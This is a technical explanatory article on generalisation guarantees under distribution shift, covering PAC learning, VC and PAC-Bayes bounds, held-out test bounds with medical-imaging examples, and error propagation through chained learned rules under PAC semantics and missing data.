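# Generalisation guarantees for learned classifiers and knowledge bases when the data distribution changes

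## Inputs, errors and changes of distribution

A learning guarantee is a mathematical bound on how often a classifier or set of rules learned from examples will be wrong on new inputs. The best-known kind, the probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, dates from the 1980s. Under this guarantee, a learner that receives enough examples will, with high probability, have an error rate below a small number fixed in advance. The bound assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the examples. In practice they often don't, for example when hospitals buy new scanners or doctors redefine diseases but the software is not updated. Distribution shift is any difference between the source of the examples and the source of the inputs in use.

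### Error relative to a distribution

A classifier is a function that gives each input a label. The input might be a chest scan, and the label "nodule" or "no nodule". Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out the standard framework, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. There is a set of all possible inputs, and a target function f that gives every input x its correct label f(x). A probability distribution D fixes how likely each input is to turn up. The learner receives pairs (x, f(x)) in which each x is an independent draw from D, so that one routine scan makes the next scan neither more nor less likely to be routine. From these pairs the learner produces a classifier h, and the error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh draw:

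error_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

The subscript matters because a classifier's error rate depends on the distribution of inputs. The examples come from the sampling distribution P, and the inputs come from the deployment distribution Q once the system is in use. In the framework that Servedio describes, P and Q are the same distribution D, as they are when a developer splits a single dataset into training and test parts. He illustrates this restriction with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

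A knowledge base stores what a system has learned as logical rules and facts, from which the system draws conclusions. From the rule "no patient with a pacemaker may enter the MRI scanner" and the fact "this patient has a pacemaker", it concludes that this patient may not enter. But some newer pacemakers are safe in a scanner, so the rule has exceptions. Its error under a distribution of patients is the probability that a patient drawn from that distribution is an exception. Such a rule can be true for nearly all patients under P and fail much more often under Q, where most patients have a newer pacemaker.

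### What can change

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) follows Moreno-Torres and colleagues in distinguishing three types of change: in the inputs X, in the relation between the inputs and their correct labels Y, and in the proportions of the labels.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the correct label of each input stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). In symbols, P(X) differs from Q(X), but P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, equals Q(Y|X). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as the usual causes in medicine. Applying software trained on adult scans to children is close to an example, since a nodule in a small lung is still a nodule. *Performance of adult-trained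 artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of such software, and all but two reported worse performance in children. The fall was steepest for lung nodules. Sensitivity, the share of real nodules that the software finds, was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. Because sensitivity is measured only on real nodules, a difference in how common nodules are in children could not alone have caused this fall, so something about the images must differ. However, this is not a pure case of covariate shift, because children also have different patterns of disease. The evidence on detection is also thin, since only three of the 20 studies dealt with detection alone and some studies shared datasets.

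**Concept shift** is a change in the correct label of the same input. For example, pathologists used to class a certain encapsulated, non-invasive thyroid tumour as a variant of papillary carcinoma, a cancer. *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)* (Wu and Hou, 2025) describes how a working group of 24 pathologists reconsidered this in 2016. The group had 109 patients whose surgeons had removed only one lobe of the thyroid, with no radioactive iodine afterwards, and all of them were alive and free of disease 10 to 26 years later. The group gave the tumour a new name without the word "carcinoma", and the World Health Organization adopted the name in its 2017 classification. The correct label for the same slide therefore changed from cancer to not cancer, and a classifier that reproduces the old labels perfectly is now wrong on every such slide.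 The criteria for the new category have also changed. The first version allowed papillae (finger-like projections) in up to 1% of the tumour, but a later revision allows no well-formed ones, so some slides have entered the category and left it again.

**A change in label frequencies**, also known as label shift or prior probability shift, makes a label more or less common without changing the distribution of inputs that carry it, so P(Y) differs from Q(Y) but P(X|Y) equals Q(X|Y). Screening for pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) is an example. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, most validated detectors come from datasets with an artificial balance of sick and healthy patients, whereas fewer than 1% of the people in a screening programme may have the disease. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of sick people and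 90% of healthy people. If 500 out of 1,000 people are sick, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly. If only 10 are sick, it flags 9 correctly and 99 wrongly.

More than 90% of the detector's alarms are false in screening, compared with 10% in the balanced group. Its error, as defined above, is 10% in both groups, but only because it is equally accurate on the sick and the healthy. If it found only 70% of the sick but cleared 95% of the healthy, its error would fall from 17.5% in the balanced group to about 5% in screening, with no improvement in the detector. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) includes accuracy, one of the most frequently used scores in medical image analysis, among those that depend on how common the disease is.

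The types of shift overlap. If the input fully determines the label, a change in label frequencies is also a covariate shift, because each input keeps its correct label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore adds a condition to its definition of covariate shift to separate the two. They differ when the input leaves the label uncertain. *Sequential label shift detection in classification data* treats a dengue outbreak as a rise in the rate of positive cases among patients with known white-cell and platelet counts, and in an outbreak the same counts make dengue more probable than before. Usage also varies, and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* applies the term "covariate shift" to any change in the inputs, whether or not their relation to the outcome stays fixed.

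Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Knowing how the data arose helps. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) recommend asking whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. A radiologist who outlines a tumour works from the image, so the image causes the label, and a different patient population then brings a covariate shift. A skin cancer causes the lesion's appearance, so the label causes the image, and one should expect changes in how common the cancer is. For concept shift, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about the mechanism behind the new labels, and part of the data may need to be relabelled.

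An increase in a model's alerts does not prove that its errors have increased, and the cause can remain unclear even in hindsight. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused a sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, but also notes that accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

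### Two senses of "out of distribution"

Researchers call inputs "out of distribution" when they don't come from P. The term covers two situations that need quite different treatment.

In one case, the input lies outside the support of P, the region of inputs to which P gives positive probability. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes such inputs as lying where the training density is zero. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate the problem with a toy example. A learner receives photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. One possible classifier goes by the animal, while another goes by the animal when the pixel is red and gives the opposite answer when it is yellow. The two agree on every photograph that P can produce, so no number of further examples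 from P would separate them, yet on photographs with a yellow pixel one is always right and the other always wrong. The expectation that a real system would not learn the second classifier rests on a belief about which classifiers learning methods favour, which the examples do not supply. Castro and colleagues likewise point out that, for scans, there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from the training data.

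In the other situation, every input was already possible under P, but some have become more common. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* mentions diagnostic variables that were infrequent at first and grow more prevalent over time, so that a model has had few chances to learn what they indicate. A single scan of an uncommon kind could have come from either P or Q, so the change is visible only in how often such scans appear. The two situations are also harder to tell apart with a finite sample. A kind of scan with probability 0.01 under P lies within the support, but the probability that 100 independent draws include no such scan is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

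According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs uses the term more narrowly, for inputs that belong to none of the known labels, such as a scan of a disease that the classifier has no label for.

### The three-kinds example

A classifier's error rate can rise greatly just because some familiar inputs become more common. Suppose that a classifier reads three kinds of scan: routine, unusual and rare. The proportions of the kinds differ between P and Q, but the distribution of scans within each kind is the same, and so is the correct label for every scan. The classifier errs on 1% of routine scans, 10% of unusual scans and 60% of rare scans.

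| Kind of scan | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Classifier errs on | Contribution to error under P | Contribution to error under Q | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.56 |
| Unusual | 0.09 | 0.30 | 10% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 3.3 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 20 |
| All scans | 1.00 | 1.00 | | **2.4%** | **15.5%** | |

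Each contribution is the probability of that kind of scan times the error rate on it, and the contributions add up to the total error. The total is 2.4% under P and 15.5% under Q, more than six times as high, though neither the classifier nor any correct label has changed. The classifier was already weak on rare scans under P, but they account for only a quarter of the error there, compared with more than three quarters under Q.

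The last column gives the density ratio, which measures how many times more probable an input is under Q than under P:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

Scans within a kind follow the same distribution under P and Q, so they all have the same ratio w(x). For one rare kind, it is 0.20/0.01 = 20. Multiplying a kind's contribution under P by this ratio gives its contribution under Q, so 0.6% becomes 12%. The ratio is infinite for an input that Q can produce and P cannot. Castro and colleagues also divide deployment by training, whereas Aaronson and colleagues use the inverse, so in their notation values close to zero are the dangerous ones.

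Total variation distance summarises the change in one number between 0 and 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. In the example, that event is "the scan is not routine", which has probability 0.10 under P and 0.50 under Q, so the distance is 0.40. Half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.40 + 0.21 + 0.19)/2, gives the same result.

A change can be small by one measure and large by the other. If 5% of the scans in use were of a kind that P never produces, and the other 95% followed P exactly, the total variation distance would be only 0.05, but the density ratio on the new kind would be infinite. Neither measure determines the error. The total variation distance between the photographs with a red pixel and those with a yellow one is 1, the largest possible, but the classifier that relies on the animal still makes no mistakes.

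Suppose a hospital knows the proportions of routine, unusual and rare scans under P and Q, but knows only its classifier's total error under P, 2.4%. With that same total, the error under Q is about 1.3% if all the errors fall on routine scans, but about 24.7% if the classifier is wrong on every rare scan and its remaining errors fall on unusual ones. Calculating the 15.5% figure requires the error rate for each kind of scan, and the assumptions that labels have not changed and that scans within each kind look as they did before. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls assumptions about the type and degree of shift indispensable, because no model can generalise to a distribution that bears no resemblance to the one behind its training data.

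## How a guarantee for a classifier is derived

A hospital that uses the classifier from the three-kinds example has only a sample of scans, so it cannot directly observe the classifier's 2.4% error under P. A guarantee is an inference from that sample to the distribution it was drawn from.

### The PAC definition

Let H be a class of rules that contains the target f. A learner PAC-learns H if it meets the following condition for every target f in H, every distribution D over the inputs, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. The learner draws m examples independently from D, where m may depend on ε and δ but not on D. With probability at least 1 − δ over this draw, it outputs a rule h whose error under the same D is at most ε:

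Pr[error_D(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, where the m examples are draws from D.

The two small numbers, ε and δ, allow for different failures. *Review of Probably Approximate Correct, by Leslie Valiant* illustrates them with a learner that has to work out which animals are mammals. Its sample will probably contain no platypuses or echidnas, so it may conclude that all mammals bear live young. That rule is wrong only for a few egg-laying animals, and ε allows for this error. There is also a minute chance that every mammal in the sample is a platypus or an echidna, in which case the learner may conclude that mammals lay eggs. That rule is wrong for nearly all mammals, and δ allows for this. But if 99.9% of the mammals that D produces are platypuses and echidnas, the learner will probably conclude that mammals lay eggs, and the rule will be approximately correct under D.

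Researchers call the PAC model "distribution-free" because D may be any distribution, but the training and test examples must both come from D. Kearns, in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, gives the example of a child in the jungle who learns to recognise life-threatening situations. The child meets tigers but no trucks, and not knowing about trucks will hardly matter while he stays in the jungle. If he moves to a city, the model requires only that he can learn the concept again from examples there. The cat and dog photographs with the red pixel are a counterexample to the stronger claim that a learner trained on any P will have low error under any Q.

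Kearns's version of the definition uses separate distributions for positive and negative examples and requires an error below ε on each. If only the label frequencies change, the total error stays below ε, because it is a weighted average of two numbers below ε. However, the learner needs enough examples of both labels, even when one is rare in practice.

The learning model in *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) differs slightly from today's. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that Valiant's learner receives only positive examples, may ask for the correct label of any input it chooses, and must output a rule with no false positives. The rule may still miss a small fraction of the positive examples, measured under the distribution that supplied the sample. Valiant considers a rule's behaviour on "unnatural"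 inputs irrelevant. This is reasonable as long as the same inputs remain natural, but that can change with the setting, since a truck is unnatural in the jungle but not elsewhere.

In his later book *Probably Approximately Correct*, Valiant (2013) accepts that induction is not logically fail-safe and that nobody should expect good generalisation if the world suddenly changes. He names two assumptions behind learning. The invariance assumption is that the setting where one applies a generalisation does not differ fundamentally from the one where one formed it. The learnable regularity assumption is that the labels follow some pattern that a learner can find with limited data and computation. Servedio illustrates the need for regularity with labels decided by coin tosses, where no number of examples would help to predict the next label. The definition expresses invariance by using a single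 distribution D for both the sample and the error, and regularity by requiring the target to belong to H.

### Finite classes

Valiant introduces the probabilistic argument with an urn that holds marbles of different types in unknown proportions. If there are ten types, his formula shows that a random sample of about 2,900 marbles is enough to make it more than 99% likely that the types missing from the sample make up less than 1% of the urn. This guarantee doesn't extend to a second urn, which could consist entirely of the missing types.

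The argument for rules is similar. Suppose each scan has 20 yes/no features, such as "the spot has a sharp edge", and each rule in H picks some of these features and flags a scan that has all of them. There are 2²⁰ such rules, or about a million. One simple learner starts with all 20 features and removes every feature that at least one positive example lacks. The resulting rule fits every example in the sample but could be wrong on other scans. The following steps bound the probability of this for any learner that outputs a rule consistent with its sample.

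1. Call a rule bad if its error under D is greater than ε. An example from D then exposes the rule, by having a label that the rule gets wrong, with probability greater than ε. The rule survives one example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so the rule survives all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m.
3. H contains at most |H| bad rules. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is at most |H|e^(−εm).
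4. This is no more than δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For the million rules, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 1,690 examples. The formula depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so a much larger class needs only modestly more examples. If rules may also require the absence of a feature, the class grows to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion rules, but the learner needs only about 2,500 examples.

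Step 1 assumes that the sample and the later inputs share a distribution, because it treats a rule's error as the probability that an example exposes it. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook chapter, lists this as a numbered assumption before its own version of the proof. The step fails without it. For example, a rule that is wrong on a tenth of rare scans and right on everything else has an error of 2% under Q, twice the permitted ε. If the examples came from Q, the rule would survive 1,690 of them with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. But examples from P expose it only 0.1% of the time, so it survives with a probability of 18%. The guarantee under P would even permit a rule that is wrong on every rare scan, because its error is only 1% under P, although it is 20% under Q.

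### Infinite classes

Counting the possible rules no longer works when a rule contains a number that can vary continuously. For example, "flag the scan if the spot is at least t millimetres wide" gives a different rule for each t, so there are infinitely many. But on m scans whose spots all have different widths, these rules can produce only m + 1 different sets of labels, because the labels depend only on how many of the spots are narrower than t.

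The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, because a single width can receive either label, but no threshold flags the smaller of two widths and clears the larger. It is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane. A class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most (em/d)^d ways when m is at least d, where e is about 2.718. For a fixed d, this bound grows much more slowly with m than 2^m, the number of conceivable labellings.

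The proof uses an imaginary second sample of m examples from the same D. A rule that fits the first sample but has an error above ε will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. When the two samples are pooled, each mistake is equally likely to fall in either half, so the probability that all of them fall in the second is at most 2^(−εm/2). This step again requires all the examples to come from one distribution, because otherwise the two halves would not be interchangeable. A union bound over the possible labellings of the pooled sample, instead of over all rules, completes the proof.

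For thresholds, with the same ε and δ as before, this argument requires about 3,630 examples, while an argument specific to thresholds requires about 300. If the learner sets t to the smallest width with a positive label, its error exceeds ε only if none of the m examples fell in a particular range of widths with probability ε, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^m. The general bound therefore requires about twelve times as many examples as necessary, even for one of the simplest classes.

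Hanneke and colleagues describe a finite VC dimension as a standard characterisation of which classes of yes/no rules can be PAC-learned, but it is not sufficient for learning in Valiant's original model. One counterexample, defined on an infinite set of inputs, is the class containing a rule that accepts every input and, for each input, a rule that accepts every input except that one. This class has VC dimension 1, and a PAC learner can learn it easily because the exception either appears in the sample or is too improbable to matter much. Valiant's learner must never accept the exception, however improbable it is, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that it cannot learn the class.

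### Held-out test sets

A hospital can get a simpler guarantee by setting aside some labelled scans and not using them to train or choose the classifier. The classifier is then a single fixed function, so the guarantee needs no union bound and does not depend on whether the classifier is a threshold or a huge neural network.

Score each test scan 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. If the scans are independent draws from P, the average of the scores has an expected value of error_P(h). Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average is likely to fall below its expected value:

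Pr[error_P(h) > test error + t] ≤ e^(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). Suppose the classifier from the three-kinds example makes 240 errors on 10,000 test scans from P. Its test error is 2.4%, and for δ = 0.05 the margin t is 1.2 percentage points, so the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the error under P is at most 3.6%. The 95% refers to the procedure, which would produce a bound that is too low for at most one test set in 20. The guarantee assumes that the hospital has not used the same test set repeatedly to choose between classifiers.

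The classifier's error under Q is still 15.5%, more than four times the bound, even though the calculation contains no mistake. The derivation relies on the expected error on the sample being equal to the true error, which Walker and Lomuscio (2024) write as an equation in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*. When the scans come from P, that equation holds for the error under P but not for the error under Q. If the hospital drew and labelled 10,000 scans from Q instead, it would find about 1,550 errors and obtain a correct bound of about 16.7%.

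Using the exact binomial distribution with the same 240 errors lowers the bound under P from 3.6% to about 2.7%. A larger test set would also lower the bound, but halving the margin takes four times as many scans. Both changes move the bound further from 15.5%.

### Vacuous bounds for neural networks

A held-out test set uses up labelled data that could have improved the classifier, and it does not explain why training worked. Researchers have therefore also sought bounds based on the training set itself. These must allow for the fact that the learner picked its network after seeing the data. Walker and Lomuscio give the standard form for a finite class, which holds for all its members at once and does not assume that any of them is perfect:

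error under D ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a class of 2^32,000,000 possible networks. With 60,000 training examples, the margin is about 1,360 percentage points. Such a bound is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Better counting alone would not solve the problem. Walker and Lomuscio note that one can often find weights that give a large network almost no error on any sample. If the labels are coin tosses, the network can therefore have a training error near zero and a true error of 50%. A bound that depends only on the class, the sample size and the training error, and that holds for every distribution, must allow for this case, so it cannot fall below 50% even for a network that learned from genuine labels.

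PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this difficulty by taking account of which weights the training found. Before looking at the training data, one chooses a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, and the bound applies to networks with weights drawn at random from it:

average error under D ≤ average training error + √((KL + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)).

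KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. It is small when the posterior stays spread over weights that were already fairly probable under the prior. Only a network that still works well after small random changes to its weights permits such a posterior.

Compression bounds replace ln|H| with b × ln 2, where b is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network in a code chosen before training. For a network that compresses from 32 million bits to 10,000, the margin with 60,000 examples falls from 1,360 percentage points to 24. The bound is then no longer vacuous, but its margin is still far larger than the 1.2 points for one of the million rules about scans, which takes only 20 bits to describe.

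Walker and Lomuscio credit Dziugaite and Roy (2017) with the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks. Zhou and colleagues (2019) then used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2024 Walker and Lomuscio still considered tight bounds for large models an open challenge and judged existing bounds too loose to predict much about a model's behaviour in practice.

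Even a perfectly tight bound would not help with distribution shift. For the three-kinds classifier, such a bound would be 2.4%, its exact error under P. A compression bound for a language model would apply to new text from the same source as its training examples, but users' prompts may come from elsewhere.

### Tightening a bound with formal verification

Walker and Lomuscio propose to tighten held-out bounds with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network gives the correct label to every input in some neighbourhood of a test input. This assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the neighbourhood. They calculate that, with 100 test examples and a test error of 5%, the probability that the bound fails would fall from 5% to 2.5% if the verified neighbourhoods together had probability 0.21 under D. They assumed this probability for the calculation and did not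 verify an actual network.

Their closed-form bound does not hold in general. The proof leaves out test examples inside the verified region, as if their loss equalled the average, but their loss is zero and the average is usually higher. For example, a network that is right throughout a verified region with probability p = 0.5 and wrong everywhere else has a true error of 50%. For 10,000 test examples and a δ of one in a million, the formula gives a margin of 2.15 percentage points. The test error would be more than that margin below 50% in about nine samples per million, while a valid bound would allow at most one.

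The idea works with a simpler argument. The total error is 1 − p times the error outside the region, so one can compute a held-out bound from the test examples outside the region and multiply it by 1 − p. This multiplies the margin by about √(1 − p). For 10,000 examples and p = 0.5, the margin falls from 1.22 to about 0.87 percentage points. Doubling the test set would reduce it by the same amount. In practice p is unknown. Walker and Lomuscio suggest estimating it from another sample from D, but leave the practical details to future work.

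Unlike a test score, a proof that a network is correct throughout a region remains valid when the data distribution changes, provided that the correct labels in that region stay the same. The region's probability, however, depends on the distribution. If a verified region contained only routine scans and covered half of all scans under P, it would cover 28% under Q, and the network's error on the remaining 72% would be unknown.

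## How the accuracy of learned rules carries through reasoning

The guarantees so far apply to a single classifier, but a knowledge base often combines several learned rules to reach one conclusion. Suppose one rule infers from a patient's appointments that the patient has a pacemaker, and another infers from the pacemaker that the patient may not enter the MRI scanner. If each rule is right for 99% of patients, the error rate of the conclusion depends on how much the two rules' exceptions overlap. Classical logic does not bound this error rate, because it guarantees a conclusion only when the premises have no exceptions.

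### Rules that hold in most situations

Valiant proposed a weaker standard for learned rules in *Robust logics* (2000). Under this standard, which researchers call PAC semantics, there is a probability distribution P over whole situations. A situation settles the truth of every fact that the rules can mention, such as which animals are squirrels and what colour each of them is. A formula φ is (1 − ε)-valid under P if

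Pr[φ is true in S] ≥ 1 − ε, where S is a situation drawn from P.

If ε = 0, the formula is perfectly valid. Juba (2012) connects this definition with PAC learning in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*. When a learner predicts one attribute from the others with error at most ε, the formula "the attribute equals the prediction" is (1 − ε)-valid.

A rule learned under the PAC model has to meet a stricter standard than an if-then rule. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, uses the rule that if x insulted someone whom z likes, z will take revenge on x. As an if-then rule, it fails only when there is such an insult and z does not take revenge. PAC learning also counts acts of revenge that the rule did not predict as errors, so a learned rule has to include other motives until its conditions hold in roughly the cases where z takes revenge.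 Each case is a passage of text, because Valiant wants language models to chain learned rules about the people and events in a passage. Juba (2019), in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, mentions an earlier system that used such rules on text and tied for the top result in the first Winograd Schema Challenge, a competition in working out what pronouns refer to.

The probability in the definition is over situations, not the individuals in them. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) gives the example "all squirrels are grey", which is 0.9-valid if at least 90% of situations contain no squirrel of another colour. Suppose each situation is a park with 50 squirrels, and each squirrel independently has a 1% chance of not being grey. The rule then holds for about 99% of squirrels, but it is true in only about 61% of parks (0.99⁵⁰). Conversely, if 90% of parks have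 no squirrels and every squirrel in the remaining parks is red, the rule is 0.9-valid even though it is false for every squirrel. The two ways of counting agree when each situation contains one individual, as with the patients above.

### How errors add up

Valiant showed that conclusions stay approximately valid under chaining, in which the output of one rule serves as input to the next. Juba extends this to every form of deduction that is sound in classical logic. Suppose each of the rules ψ₁, …, ψₖ is (1 − εᵢ)-valid under the same distribution P, and together they entail φ, meaning that φ is true whenever all of them are. Then φ is (1 − ε₁ − … − εₖ)-valid under P.

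1. If φ is false in a situation, at least one of the rules is also false there, because otherwise entailment would make φ true.
2. The probability that φ is false is therefore at most the probability that at least one rule is false.
3. By the union bound, that probability is at most ε₁ + … + εₖ.

Ten rules that are each 0.99-valid give a conclusion that is at least 0.90-valid. A hundred such rules give no guarantee, because their error rates add up to 1.

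The length of the proof does not matter, because the sum has one term per rule, however often the proof uses it. A proof that applies "all squirrels are grey" to fifty squirrels adds ε to the sum only once, since ε already accounts for every situation that contains any exception to the rule.

The rules must hold under one common distribution, because step 3 adds the probabilities of events under a single P. Suppose the appointment rule is 0.99-valid for the patients of one hospital and the scanner rule is 0.99-valid for the patients of another. At either hospital, one of the two rules has no known error rate, so the conclusion has no guarantee. Valiant includes a similar condition in his example, where rules with 90% accuracy justify a lower bound such as 80% for a chained conclusion, "assuming some stability on the probability distribution". The condition also fails when a system applies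 its rules only to selected or changed cases.

The sum is often pessimistic. If a hundred 0.99-valid rules all fail in the same 1% of situations, their conclusion is still 0.99-valid. If they fail independently, all of them hold in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of situations. But Juba proves that nobody can improve on the sum without knowing more about the distribution. He constructs a distribution that attains the bound, assuming that no rule follows from the others and that the error rates add up to less than 1.

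1. Some situation S₀ satisfies all the rules, because the result above gives them a positive probability of being true together.
2. For each rule ψᵢ, some situation Sᵢ violates that rule and no other. If there were no such situation, the other rules would entail ψᵢ.
3. Let the new distribution give probability εᵢ to each Sᵢ and the remaining probability to S₀.

Each rule ψᵢ is false only in Sᵢ, so its error rate is εᵢ. All the rules are true together only in S₀, which has probability 1 − ε₁ − … − εₖ. With a hundred rules that each fail in 1% of situations, the same construction gives S₀ probability zero, so every situation makes one of the rules false.

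This worst case applies to the conclusion that all the rules are true. A weaker conclusion may have a lower error rate. For example, if a conclusion has two proofs that use different rules, it can be false only when both proofs contain a false rule, so its error rate is at most the smaller of the two proofs' sums of rule error rates.

### Certifying rules from complete examples

A complete example shows every fact in a situation. Ge and Juba note that if a rule, fixed in advance, has no violation in m independent complete examples from P, one can accept it as (1 − ε)-valid with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

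m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

This is the finite-class bound for a class with only one rule. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 300 examples are enough.

If a hospital wants 95% confidence in ten rules together, it can allow each rule a δ of 0.005. Each rule then needs about 530 examples, but the same 530 can be used for all ten. The ten error rates add up to at most 0.10, so a conclusion that relies on all ten rules is at least 0.90-valid.

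With complete examples, the hospital can also test the ten rules together instead of adding their errors. "All ten rules are true" is itself a formula, so 300 examples that violate none of the rules certify the whole set as 0.99-valid, along with everything that follows from it. The same 300 examples would be enough for a hundred rules. The hospital has to add the errors only when the rules were certified separately, for instance by different teams using different samples. Both methods require the hospital to fix the rules before looking at the examples. If it picks them from a larger set of candidates because they fit the sample, the guarantee must also account for the number of candidates, as in the bound for finite classes.

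With complete examples, however, the hospital would hardly need to reason, because it could count how often the conclusion is true, as Juba points out in his 2012 paper. Reasoning becomes useful when examples leave facts out, as when a hospital's records contain test results but not whether the patient has the disease.

### Missing facts

Michael's *Learning from Partial Observations* models missing information with a masking process. P produces a complete situation, and the masking process determines which of its facts the learner sees. The visible facts are always correct, but which facts are hidden may depend on the situation. Juba gives the example of a survey in which people with unusually high or low incomes are less inclined to state them.

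In *Partial observability and learnability* (2010), Michael introduces a parameter η to measure how much the masking process conceals. The process is at most (1 − η)-concealing for a set of rules if, whenever one of these rules is false in a situation, the learner sees a violation of it with probability at least η. If a rule fails in more than a fraction ε of situations, each incomplete example then shows a violation with probability at least ηε. Replacing ε by ηε in the earlier calculation gives

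m ≥ ln(1/δ)/(ηε).

For η = 0.1, with ε and δ as before, the hospital needs about 3,000 examples without a visible violation, ten times as many as with complete examples.

The visibility of the exceptions matters, not the overall completeness of the records. The rule that no patient with a pacemaker may enter the scanner is false for patients whose pacemaker is safe there. If the records note that the pacemaker is safe for only one in ten of those patients, η is 0.1, even if everyone else's records are complete. Juba calculates that when a masking process hides each fact independently with probability 1/2, a violation that involves k facts is visible with probability 1/2ᵏ. A rule about three facts would then need about 2,400 examples, and a rule about ten facts more than 300,000.

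Ge and Juba prove that every method needs a similar number of examples. If exactly one violation in ten is visible, their lower bound is about 1,150 examples for a method that must accept perfectly valid rules and reject rules that are not 0.99-valid, each with 95% probability. The bound holds because a sample without visible violations looks just like one from a distribution under which the rule has no exceptions, so the method has to accept the rule. Without the proof's generous rounding, the same argument gives about 2,940 examples, so 3,000 is close to the minimum.

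If violations of a rule are never visible, no number of examples can show how accurate the rule is. Suppose the rule is that pacemakers are unsafe in a scanner, and no record states whether a patient's pacemaker is safe. A hospital with no safe pacemakers and a hospital with many could then have identical records. Ge and Juba state this as an impossibility result. For any ε between 0 and 1, there are two distributions that produce identical masked examples, although the rule is always true under one and false with probability at least ε under the other.

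The result as stated is slightly too broad, because masking may depend on the situation. If clerks left a patient's age blank exactly when the pacemaker was safe, the blanks would reveal the exceptions. But a learner could use this clue only if it knew about the clerks' habit, since the same blanks could appear for another reason in a hospital where the rule has no exceptions.

Even when some violations are visible, masked examples alone cannot reveal the value of η. They show only how often a violation is visible, which is the rule's error rate times the probability of seeing a violation when there is one. If 0.1% of records show a violation, the rule may fail for 0.1% of patients with every exception on record, or for 10% of patients with only one exception in a hundred on record. The hospital could distinguish these cases by filling in the missing facts for a random sample of patients.

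### Implicit learning

A system can also reason from incomplete examples without first certifying any rules. In his 2012 paper, Juba describes an aviary visitor who knows that all the birds there fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time, the visitor sees that most of the birds do not eat fish. The visitor can conclude that most of them fly, without having watched them fly or been told how many are penguins.

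Juba's algorithm does the same for any query, meaning a formula whose validity someone wants to check.

1. For each example, it fills in the visible facts in the background knowledge and the query.
2. It searches for a proof of the query, considering only a limited class of proofs so that the search stays fast.
3. It accepts the query if the search fails on at most a fraction ε of the examples.

The guarantee has a margin γ on either side of ε and requires ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm rejects the query if "the background knowledge implies the query" is not (1 − ε − γ)-valid. With the same probability, it accepts the query if there are additional rules that complete a proof of it within the limited class and, in at least a fraction 1 − ε + γ of examples, the visible facts show all these rules to be true. The learning is implicit because the algorithm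 never writes these rules down.

For ε = 0.10 and γ = δ = 0.05, about 600 examples are enough. Suppose that 560 of 600 birds refuse fish. The algorithm can prove that each of these 560 birds is not a penguin and therefore flies. It finds no proof for the other 40, or about 7%, which is less than ε, so it accepts the query. If fewer than 85% of the birds could fly, the algorithm would accept the query with a probability of at most 5%.

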